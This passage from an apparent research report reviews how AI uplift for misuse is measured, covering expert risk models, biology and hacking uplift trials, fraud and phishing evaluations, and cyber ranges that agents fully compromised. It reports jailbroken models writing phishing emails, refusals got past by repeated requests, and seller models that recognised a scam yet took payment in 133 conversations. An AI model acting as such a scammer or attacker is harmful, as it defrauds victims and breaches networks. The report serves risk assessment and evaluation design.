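Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one of the nine cyber scenarios, which involved ransomware, so the other eight depend on how well Claude imitated them. In the ransomware scenario, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiplied, and the experts' estimate of the increase in total harm was in places more than ten times as large as Claude's. If the other eight models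 have the same gap, they understate the increase in harm.

The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did. They were five roles played by one model, so they are likely to share its errors, and readers could easily mistake their agreement for confidence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) also found closer agreement among models than among people, on a different question. The middle 90% of estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8% for language models and from 0% to 70% for 1,321 AI researchers. Nobody knows the right answer to that question, so the narrow range is not evidence of accuracy.

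The human estimates also had problems. They came from only nine people, who differed widely on quantities, and the differences grew for more capable AI. One expert gave a figure a third of the baseline they had been shown, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. Experts far from the group's average should generally have reported wider ranges, but some reported ranges that were barely wider.

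The benchmarks are another weak point because neither contains anything like a ransom negotiation. The risk model links the victim's decision to pay to Cybench, on the grounds that its cryptography puzzles give some indication of the quality of the encryption. An AI model could become far more persuasive without changing its Cybench score. This matters for compound misuse because deception and extortion are often the stages that make a break-in profitable.

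The method for converting a benchmark score into a level of ability was also crude. The best agent the authors knew of had found the flaw in five BountyBench tasks, which they ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. The authors added up these ranks and treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, because the first 14 ranks have a similar sum. The agent had solved only two of those 14.

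The 2025 column is out of date, and the results for AI that solves both benchmarks are probably a better guide to the AI models of late 2026. An assessor can update the risk models by entering a new score, without interviewing anyone again. But once AI solves every task in a benchmark, the score can't rise with further progress, and the experts would need to judge harder tasks. The risk models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities and that defenders don't adapt, both of which raise the estimates.

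Murray and colleagues accept most of this and advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They defend publishing them because explicit numbers let experts pinpoint where they disagree. The pilot supports this defence, since its two groups could have agreed that AI gave attackers "some" help, and only the gap between 33% and 60% exposed their dispute over whether puzzles resemble real malware work. A developer can use that dispute to decide what to test next. The defence is much weaker for the eight simulated scenarios, because two of Claude's roles may disagree where real experts do not.

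### Campaigns that cross harm domains

Some of the nine scenarios cross domains if fraud or extortion counts as a separate domain from cyber. The amateur's phishing ends in invoice fraud, and the ransomware groups have to extort their victims after breaking in. But the models contain no biological or propaganda stages, and they measure all harm in dollars. Murray and colleagues also intend the method for biological weapons and harmful manipulation, though they have tested it mainly on cyberattacks.

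In the scenario about selling access, the seller's work ends when the stolen passwords go on the market, but most of the harm comes later, when somebody uses them. Murray and colleagues added a rough estimate for buyers who deploy ransomware and left out other uses. They suggest linking models in future, so that the output of the access model becomes an input to the ransomware model.

Links between domains would be harder to build. An assessor would need a way to compare deaths or political damage with dollars, and estimates from different specialists, since few people can judge both a network intrusion and a propaganda operation. In each draw, the current simulation takes every value from one expert, which preserves that person's overall optimism or pessimism. With a separate expert for each domain, the assessor would have to estimate how success in one domain affects success in the next.

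## Controlled trials that compare people with and without AI

The experts in the previous section guessed how much AI would help an attacker. An uplift trial measures this directly by giving the same task to people with and without AI and comparing their results.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the offenders they worry about and randomly assign some of them to use AI. The group without AI can normally still use the web, but the researchers block chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. Both groups get the same task and time limit, and ideally the scorers don't know which group produced the work. People who drop out count as failures, because otherwise the trial would compare only the people who finished. Researchers report the result with a 95% interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data.

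Researchers also have to decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on. Commercial models refuse some dangerous requests, and developers add separate programs, called classifiers, that block dangerous exchanges. A trial with safeguards on measures how much the product helps an ordinary user, while a trial with them off measures how much the model could help someone who had got around them.

Controlled trials that compare people with and without AI are recent. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a trial for only one of seven large developers, Anthropic, as of July 2025. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon.

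### Biology on a screen and at the bench

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices hard biology problems that required only a computer. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. Those in the AI group could use several leading models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, with safeguards on. About 90% of this group showed no sign of difficulty with the safeguards.

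Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, or about 3.4 times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so the odds ratio is larger here than the ratio of the accuracies. Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four tests that experts took.

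AI made no clear difference on one of the eight tests, where the average score was 0.53 with AI and 0.58 without. Both groups had received the key published paper for that task, so they may have had to read the literature but not search for it. Errors in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected the result, so it is only weak evidence that part of the uplift on the other tests came from AI helping people find the right literature. An offender with a knowledgeable accomplice might not need that help.

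The assignment was only partly random. Forty-seven participants with science or engineering backgrounds were randomly assigned to work with or without AI, while ten without such backgrounds alternated between AI and no AI in a fixed order.

AI helped much less with laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the web alone or the web plus models from the same three companies, with the safety classifiers off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to teach themselves five tasks that together model making a virus.

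The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with an interval of 0.24 to 2.62. This interval includes a large drop in success, no effect, and the 2.5-fold rise from the five-stage example above.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI gave no uplift.

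The more detailed measures mostly favoured AI. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI arm succeeded about six days sooner. The AI arm was also ahead at 21 of the 22 procedural steps tracked. Using a statistical model fitted afterwards, the researchers estimated a 1.42-fold gain on a typical task, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

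If that gain multiplied across three tasks, success at all three would rise by a factor of 2.9. The model's estimate for the three core tasks together was only 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35). The intervals are too wide for firm conclusions, but two things could explain a shortfall. The AI arm did slightly worse at completing one of the three tasks. Also, people who are good at one laboratory task are probably good at the others, which weakens compounding.

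### Why both results can be right

The two trials used models of the same generation, and the bench trial had the weaker safeguards, so the difference in their results probably comes from the tasks. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, which ran the bench trial, compares written tests to a driver's manual, since memorising the manual doesn't show how well someone drives. Participants in both arms rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold and move things.

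The bench trial also gave people about 150 hours rather than at most 13. With that much time, someone using only the web may eventually find the information a model would have provided on the first day. AI would then do more to speed up learning than to change what people could do by the end, which fits the cell culture result.

Written tests and bench trials could give very different results for the same AI. Suppose a novice must work out the right method and then carry it out. If AI raises the chance of working out the method from 50% to 90% but leaves the chance of carrying it out at 7%, the chance of completing both stages rises from 3.5% to 6.3%. A written test would show a large gain. A bench trial with 77 people per arm would produce about three completions without AI and five with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

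Participants struggled with planning as well as manual work, and AI did not always help with the planning. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard, because people usually learn sterile technique from a teacher, yet more than half of the web-only arm taught themselves. Assembling DNA was much harder, partly because participants had to choose the right fragments and reagents, and the models often got these wrong. So the researchers misjudged which stage was the bottleneck, and better models could ease it without any improvement in people's manual skill. The result is a poor guide to how much the models of late 2026 would help.

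### Developers' own trials

Anthropic ran a written trial for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026. Biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders checked for 18 errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Anthropic reports that 12 people using Mythos Preview without safeguards made an average of 4.3 of these errors, and ten people using an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, made an average of 6.6. Six people with only the web did significantly worse than the Mythos Preview group.

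Nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the best one contained two fatal errors. If a single fatal error makes the procedure fail, a drop from 6.6 to 4.3 fatal errors may not change the chance of success at all. The drop matters only if someone can find and fix the remaining errors. Five protocols that the model wrote on its own as an agent averaged 4.0 fatal errors, so the biologists working with it seem to have added little.

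Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 relies on expert ratings and on an exercise in which every team had the model. Five biologists, each paired with a specialist in using AI, devised ways to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were generalists and two were plant specialists, and graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

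That exercise compares generalists with specialists when both have AI. It has no arm without AI, and participants' opinions about whether AI helped are a poor substitute for one. In the bench trial, people without AI became more convinced over the weeks that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it did.

Expert ratings have a different weakness, which is that they can come from only a few people who disagree widely. Of the three chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1, two rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's and the third gave it zero. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably cannot replace top weapons scientists, but objects that the human evaluations may involve fewer than ten experts.

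### Hacking

The closest thing to a trial of a whole campaign is one that RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute from September 2025 to January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which gave 157 people three practice attacks, each a chain of linked steps. Half had access to AI, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half did not.

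Uplift in completing a whole chain was generally not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without AI, so uplift in completing them was hard to measure. Novices' gains were largest on the first questions of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, a mixture of basic skill and the motivation to keep going. It could affect how many people attempt an attack more than how often those who would have tried anyway succeed.

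Safeguards were on, and half of the AI users met refusals. Of those, 40% needed three or more follow-up requests, which cost them time.

These results described an older way of using AI by the time RAND published them in May 2026. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets a model act as an agent, using models publicly available in April. Claude Code solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that contained no meaningful cyber knowledge. The human participants had up to eight hours and used chatbots, so a novice had to understand each answer and act on it, whereas an agent does most of that work itself. The trial therefore measured people's difficulty in using AI as much as the AI's ability, and the two can change at different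 speeds. The challenges had no active defenders, so they leave out much of what makes a real intrusion hard.

### Persuasion

In persuasion experiments, researchers usually randomise the targets. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes one in which 1,406 people each had a single conversation with a chatbot. The chatbot either argued against their view on universal basic income or discussed an unrelated topic. The argument moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations (interval 0.305 to 0.412), or about half a point on a five-point scale. When an AI assistant instead slipped arguments into people's everyday use of it over eight weeks, the effect was a tenth as large.

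A propagandist who relied on the first number would badly overestimate what a covert campaign could do. Both numbers come from a comparison with a chat on another subject, so neither measures uplift in the sense used here. To measure uplift, researchers would need to compare the chatbot with what the propagandist would otherwise have used, such as human-written posts or paid commenters.

Changing people's opinions is also only a step towards getting them to do what a campaign wants. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes experiments that measured petition-related behaviour as well as attitudes. The effects on behaviour were also sizable, but according to the paper, they don't always match the effects on attitudes.

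### What the trials leave out

None of these trials covers a whole campaign, from choosing a victim to collecting the payoff. The bench trial left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and its participants practised separate tasks without joining them into one procedure. The RAND trial linked its steps, but they were all technical, and participants did not have to sort stolen files or negotiate with a victim.

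The participants also represent a narrow range of offenders. James Zhang describes offenders by technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the domain, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Most participants in the biology trials were novices who worked alone for a fixed number of hours with whatever the researchers supplied. A group that can pay a specialist to get past one hard stage might gain more from AI than any of its members would alone, or less if the specialist already does everything AI could. Using employees of AI companies as volunteers can also mislead. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such evaluations, notes that these employees may be more technically sophisticated than many of the people who pose a threat.

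### A trial of a whole campaign

Researchers could test the extortionist's five stages with harmless substitutes. Participants would pick a company from invented profiles, solve a puzzle to open a closed archive, find the important documents in it, estimate the company's finances, and negotiate a refund with an actor playing its manager. Each task needs some of the same skill as the real stage but produces nothing an offender could use.

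The basic design would compare people who have AI at all five stages, at only one stage, and at none. Everyone would have web access. Participants would use only supplied computers, as in the bench trial, so that the researchers could switch AI on and off between stages.

In the five-stage example above, 3.1% of campaigns succeed without AI and 7.8% with it. The number of people needed in each arm is approximately

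n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (80% "power"). Here n = 7.84 × 0.102 / 0.00216, or about 370 people per arm.

That is 740 people, nearly five times as many as in the bench trial. But if each spent 20 hours on the five tasks, the total would be 14,800 hours, compared with more than 22,000 in the bench trial. A trial of this size would be expensive but feasible.

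*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues against this approach. Based on a trial run with volunteers, it concludes that formal hypothesis testing makes little sense for uplift studies, which should instead describe in detail how AI changes people's work. Closely observing ten people could show where a model's mistakes enter a campaign, but not whether AI more than doubles the success rate. With ten people per arm and the rates above, there is about a one-in-three chance that nobody in either arm would finish.

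Comparing no AI with AI at every stage shows the total effect but not where it comes from. For that, researchers can use a factorial design, which tests combinations. In a simple version, chance decides separately whether each person gets AI for the first two stages and whether they get it for the last three. This makes four groups, whose expected success rates in the five-stage example are:

| | No AI in last three stages | AI in last three stages |
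|---|---|---|
| No AI in first two stages | 3.1% | 5.4% |
| AI in first two stages | 4.5% | 7.8% |

Early help adds 1.4 points for people without late help and 2.4 points for people with it. The one-point difference is the interaction, the extra effect of having both. This interaction is expected if the success rates of the stages multiply, since early help raises the overall success rate by a factor of 1.44 with or without late help. If the factors differed, that would be evidence of another effect, such as people using time saved in early stages for later ones, or early AI mistakes spoiling later work.

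The interaction is very hard to detect from completed campaigns. The table below gives the number of people needed for several comparisons, all at 80% power and a 5% significance level.

| Comparison | Outcome | Expected result | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at all stages or none | Campaign succeeds | 7.8% against 3.1% | 370 |
| AI at one stage or none | Campaign succeeds | 3.75% against 3.1% | 13,300 |
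| AI at one stage or none | That stage succeeds | 60% against 50% | 385 |
| Early help combined with late help | Campaign succeeds | Interaction of 1 point | 15,400 |

A better plan is to have everyone attempt every stage. Someone who fails to open the archive would get a prepared copy and carry on, while the researchers recorded the failure. If the researchers randomly assigned AI access separately at each stage, each of the five comparisons would have half the participants with AI and half without. About 770 people would then be enough to measure the effect of AI at every stage, because each person would count in all five comparisons. Only one in 32 would have AI at all five stages, so comparing people who have AI throughout with people who never have it would still require separate groups.

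To look for interactions, researchers could focus on two neighbouring stages, such as sorting the documents and estimating the finances. If help with sorting changed the effect of help with estimating by 10 points, they would need nearly 800 people in each of four groups to detect it. That total is about four times what they would need to detect a 10-point effect of either kind of help alone. Participants would have to carry their own notes from one stage to the next, because prepared notes would remove the mistakes the researchers were looking for.

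All of these numbers assume people of similar skill, so researchers should recruit enough experts and enough beginners to analyse each group separately.

### Counting partial progress

Researchers need fewer participants if they count the stages each person passes before failing. In the five-stage example, people without AI pass an average of 0.97 stages before their first failure, and people with AI pass 1.38. Detecting that difference would take about 190 people per arm, half as many as detecting the difference in completed campaigns. Researchers would have missed most of the gains from AI in the bench trial, the RAND trial and Anthropic's protocol trial if they had recorded only completion.

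Counting partial progress can also exaggerate the danger. Suppose the fifth stage is the bottleneck from the earlier example, with a 0.01 chance of success that AI doesn't change. AI still raises the average number of stages passed from 0.94 to 1.31, almost the same gain as before, but fewer than one campaign in 700 succeeds even with AI. The score barely distinguishes a campaign that AI makes feasible from one that remains nearly hopeless. Researchers should report the results for each stage beside the total, and test the hardest stage separately with enough people to measure it.

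### Ethical limits

Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to extort a real company or make a dangerous virus, so every trial needs substitute tasks. The most dangerous stages are often the hardest to imitate safely. A trial that covers a whole campaign could also teach participants how to combine separate skills into a working scheme. The substitute tasks should differ enough from the real ones to prevent this, but that makes the results harder to apply to real offenders.

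Publication also carries a risk, because a paper that identifies the bottleneck shows offenders where to spend their money. Hong and colleagues had an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assess this risk before publishing. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, evaluators should disclose as much about the task as is feasible without spreading hazardous information.

Even with a perfect substitute for the real task, a trial would miss some of what limits offenders. Paid volunteers face no risk of arrest and don't need accomplices they can trust. A trial can therefore measure whether volunteers could complete a campaign with AI, but not how many people would choose to start one.

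## Automated tests that run a whole sequence

A trial of a whole campaign would need hundreds of volunteers. Researchers can avoid recruiting them by testing the AI model alone, either with prepared questions or by letting it act as the offender against simulated victims and computers. They can repeat such a test thousands of times and run it again whenever a new model appears. But few automated tests include people working without AI, so most measure what a model can do but not how much it adds to what people can do without it.

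An end-to-end evaluation runs a sequence of stages and scores how far the sequence gets. Researchers use the term loosely. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test of a Chinese model, includes a benchmark for "end-to-end exploits" that starts with a known software flaw and ends with working attack code. This would be only part of the break-in in the extortionist's campaign.

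### Six stages of fraud

In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026), Mai, Gausen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked 14 models for help with romance scams, identity theft, and CEO scams, in which an offender poses as an executive to make an employee transfer money. They divided each crime into six stages: planning, gathering information about targets, faking identities or documents, engaging the victim, avoiding detection, and scaling up to reach more victims. Law enforcement and policy experts checked the scenarios.

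Each scenario had twelve prompts, with an opening question and a follow-up for every stage. The researchers wrote versions for lone offenders with and without technical skill, and for an organised group. Across all variations in wording and model settings, they ran 20,088 evaluations.

Another model, GPT-4.1, graded each response from 1 to 6 on two scales. "Actionability" measured whether the response contained material an offender could use. A 2 meant generic information, a 4 meant material ready for immediate use, and a 6 meant a tool that could do the job with minimal human direction. "Information access" compared the response with a web search. A 2 meant the response matched basic search results, and a 3 meant it organised the information more efficiently than manual research.

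On actionability, 88.5% of responses scored 2 or below and 5.6% scored 4 or above. Among responses from models with their safeguards removed, 22.5% scored 4 or above. Models gave more help when requests did not state a criminal purpose.

Information access scores were higher. About a third of responses scored 3 or more, and a quarter scored exactly 3. The responses might therefore have helped an offender plan a scam faster, even if the offender could have found all the information elsewhere.

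Mai and colleagues conclude that text models provide relatively little uplift for fraud unless the offender makes an extensive effort to get round the safeguards. This conclusion applies more to the commercial models of 2025 than to what AI could do. The model with the highest predicted score for usable material was a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 without safeguards, and newer or larger models did not generally score higher. The scores seem to reflect whether a model complies at least as much as how capable it is. The study therefore can't show how much a strong model would help without safeguards, and the newest model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now well behind the best.

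Another limitation is that the prompts were fixed. A real offender who got a vague answer would rephrase the question, try another model or give up on that stage, but the test moved on to the next question. Nobody tried to use the answers on a victim. The test also covered only text, although much of the reported AI fraud involves synthetic images and video. Experts judged what a web search would have found, but nobody in the study ran one for comparison.

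The main gap for compound misuse is that each score covers a single response. The grader saw the earlier conversation, but the published averages don't show how often the model gave usable help at every stage of one conversation. Suppose a model produces ready-to-use material 22.5% of the time at each of the six stages. The offender would get such material at all six stages in about one conversation in 7,700 if those responses are scattered at random, but this could happen in more than one in five if they are concentrated in the same conversations.

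### Phishing and the choice of comparison

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 phishing emails written by several AI models to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked on a link. The volunteers knew they were in a study about email, which may have made them more careful than usual.

The study covers two steps, writing the message and getting a response, but doesn't test whether a click leads to a payment. One of the twelve, an 85-year-old retired doctor, told the researchers about a real scam that had deceived him but failed when his bank declined the transaction, a stage the study didn't cover. Heiding and Lermen also had no comparison group that received human-written emails, so the 11% doesn't measure uplift.

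*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) compared phishing emails by AI with emails by human experts. The AI looked up information about each target online and then wrote a personal email, which joins reconnaissance to deception. Of the people who received these emails, 54% clicked, the same rate as for the experts' emails. The rate for a control group's emails was 12%.

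AI therefore multiplied clicks by 4.5 for an offender who would otherwise have sent something like the control emails, but it did not raise the success rate for one who could already write as well as the experts. Because AI took less time than the manual work, even the skilled offender could have sent more emails in the same hours.

### Scams that depend on conversation

In a romance-baiting scam, the offender builds affection or friendship over weeks and then steers the victim towards a fake investment site. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations, most of them low-level workers and many of those trafficked. They described three stages: contacting people in bulk, building trust, and extracting money. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages,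 and the other 13% handled extraction, money laundering, technology and management.

These shares give a rough idea of where AI could save the most labour. If AI took over all the conversation and the other 13% of the work stayed the same, labour would fall by a factor of at most about 7.7, according to Amdahl's formula. The saving in money might be much smaller, because insiders said trafficked labour still cost less than AI. All 34 people the researchers interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards said their operations used ChatGPT daily, mainly to polish messages, translate and draft replies. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish.

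The operations gave the last stage to their most skilled people because a mistake there could waste weeks of work. This matches Kremer's prediction about sequential production. So AI could do most of the work in these scams without handling the stage that insiders considered most delicate.

Gressel and colleagues then tested trust-building with volunteers. For seven days, 22 people exchanged messages with two partners they believed were human. One was human, and the other was an AI agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The volunteers complied with 46% of the AI's requests and 18% of the human's.

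In a group this small, the difference is between about ten people and four. The human partners were also a weak baseline, because they had six hours of training and lacked a professional scammer's experience. The human and AI partners recommended different apps, and ten of the 32 people who enrolled left before the end. The result is decent evidence that an AI agent could keep up a false friendship for a week. It is much weaker evidence that an agent could get money from victims, since installing a free app costs them nothing.

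In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) tested a much shorter scam on ten current models. One copy of the model plays a seller who offers free furniture and asks for a delivery fee in advance, and a second copy plays the buyer. The seller's instructions included no attempt to bypass its safeguards. The buyer paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations (61%), usually by the third turn. Running both copies cost about 2.5 cents per payment.

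Grok 4.7 refused every time, while Claude Opus 5.5 got paid in 25 of its 120 conversations and Kimi K3 in 99. Payment also depended on the type of buyer. When the seller complied, three of the four types paid 87–92% of the time, but the fourth, who wanted some proof of the seller's identity, paid 21%.

The simulated buyers had instructions to want the furniture and to accept a delivery fee in principle, so the 61% isn't an estimate of how often people would fall for the scam. The test also left out the marketplace account, the listing and the payment account, which an offender would have to supply. The crime scripts for fraud suggest that an account that can safely receive stolen money may be the hardest part.

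These results look very different from those of Mai and colleagues, whose models mostly refused or gave generic answers. Squire used newer models, but the task probably mattered too. A question about how to commit fraud is fairly easy to recognise, while a chat about delivering a patio set looks much like ordinary selling. In 472 conversations, the seller identified the situation as a scam in its reasoning or messages, but in 133 of those it still took the money.

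Squire scored what happened to the buyer's money, which is closer to the harm in a real campaign than a count of refusals. Counting refusals would have been misleading because Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol Pro never refused outright, but when the buyer was suspicious they almost always agreed to payment on delivery, so the buyer lost nothing.

### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a person or model attacks in many steps. Each step has to produce something the next one needs, such as a password or access to another machine, so the stages depend on each other more than they can in a list of questions. One of the ranges AISI uses, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

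Ranges became more important as shorter tests became too easy for models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a suite of tasks that each test a single skill. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the tasks that models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The next two leading models finished nearly all of the longest tasks, so the suite could no longer measure the limits of their abilities.

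The table shows how results on the ranges changed during 2026. The score for the first version of Claude Mythos Preview comes from The Decoder, and the December results come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| AISI's report | Range | Model | Runs that finished the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
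| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All completed runs |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | All completed runs |

In a long attack, small differences in reliability at each step make a large difference to how often a model finishes. If all 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and failed independently, raising reliability at each step from 96.3% to 98.4% would double the share of completed attacks from 30% to 60%. Real steps vary in difficulty and a model can retry some of them, but this compounding is one reason a model can go from almost never finishing a range to finishing it regularly within a few months.

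For the same reason, evaluators also record partial progress. AISI tracks the average number of steps a model completes as it uses more tokens (words or parts of words), up to 100 million. The consultancy Booz Allen scores how far a model gets through the kill chain on a live network, using network traffic and machine logs instead of the model's own report of its success.

The first two ranges were small, undefended networks, and the model began with access to them. Zero Energy is a harder range that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate networks for corporate, management and research systems. AISI did not plant a route through it. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the models were told only to gain administrative control of the research systems and had to work out how. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and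 cost $168. For GPT-6 Astra, it took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, so the ordinary products might have refused the same work. An offender could instead use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. In tests from July, AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 got as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released less than seven months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older. If these lags persist, open models might solve Zero Energy within about a year, though the lag may be different on Zero Energy because it is a harder range.

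### Single tasks and whole attacks

Tests by the security company Irregular allow a comparison between separate tasks and joined ones for the same models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which the company produced with OpenAI, gives these average success rates:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking a network (single tasks) | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws (single tasks) | 85% | 100% |
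| Evading defences (single tasks) | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |

The single-task scores rose only slightly, partly because two of them were already near the maximum. Success in the multi-stage scenarios rose by a factor of 2.2. If each scenario needed exactly one task of each kind, multiplying the single-task improvements would predict a factor of only 1.3. The scenarios may contain more steps than that, and they also test planning and recovery from failed attempts, which short tasks hardly measure. A developer who had looked only at the single tasks would have underestimated the change.

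Irregular also tested both models on 226 challenges that use real, current software and devices with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the hardest category. Irregular concludes that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This is consistent with the Zero Energy result, because a network with good security controls can still have small weaknesses that a patient attacker can combine into a route through it.

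### What live defenders would change

Zero Energy had software that automatically protected individual machines, but no human or AI security team to respond to an intrusion. AISI had also turned off a Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation. Zorz adds that a misconfigured router let the models skip part of the attack, which AISI had not intended. They could reach the internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

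GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both have perfect scores without defenders, but speed would matter against a security team. Suppose, for illustration, that the team had a 5% chance each hour of noticing the intruder and shutting it out. GPT-6.2 Astra would finish its 15.4-hour run undetected about 45% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra would finish its 42.6-hour run undetected about 11% of the time.

Defenders would also make each stage depend on how the earlier ones were carried out. A clumsy early step might succeed but still alert the security team, making every later step less likely to succeed. Evasion, the one skill in Irregular's table that barely improved, could then become the bottleneck. AISI has said it plans to add active defences to its ranges.

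However, an undefended range can be realistic for some targets. A ransomware group that attacks a small firm may not meet any response until the files are encrypted, while a state that attacks an electricity supplier should expect someone to be watching the network. The same test result can therefore overstate the danger to the electricity supplier but reflect the danger to the small firm fairly well.

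### Do capability tests measure risk?

In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025), Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue, according to Mai and colleagues, that tests of what models can do may give a misleading picture of risk if they ignore whether AI makes an attack cheaper, enables people who previously could not attempt it, or helps offenders work on a larger scale. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also tested three models, which complied with most requests but were only moderately accurate on complex tasks.

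The point about accuracy is out of date, at least in cyber, because models that finish every run on a hardened network without human help are no longer limited in that way. The broader point still holds, since a high score alone is not evidence of uplift.

Some newer tests partly answer the objection by reporting costs, such as $168 for a run on Zero Energy or 2.5 cents for a simulated payment. An assessor still has to compare these costs with what the offender would otherwise pay, which can be surprisingly low, as the interviews with scam workers showed. AISI's estimate of 20 expert hours for The Last Ones comes closer to a baseline, since an assessor can put a price on an expert's time. But this baseline applies only to offenders who would otherwise have hired an expert, not to those who would never have tried.

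Assessing barriers to entry requires a different kind of test, one that shows what a beginner must contribute. AISI's range results suggest that a beginner may need to contribute very little once the model is running. The RAND follow-up described in the previous section suggests the same, since prompts without cyber knowledge were enough. Neither study shows how a beginner would get a model without safeguards, choose a profitable victim or collect the money. AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, and a person steering the agent might get better results than the agent did alone.

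Another reply is that capability tests are more informative when a model succeeds than when it fails. Zhang quotes the machine learning researcher David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. Success on Zero Energy shows that the models can do what the test requires under those conditions, while a failure might have reflected a small budget or poor supporting software. This is a reason to use the tests as a source of warnings, but a capability score is still not an estimate of harm.

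Zhang wants evaluators to state in advance which attacker a test represents, something they often leave unclear. For Zero Energy, that attacker would have a leading model without safeguards, a few hundred dollars, a foothold near the target and no security team to worry about. Few criminals fit that description today, but many more would if open models caught up with the leading ones.

### Joining stages and joining domains

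The tests differ in how much of a campaign they connect and in where they stop.

| Test | Stages joined | Final outcome | Comparison without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
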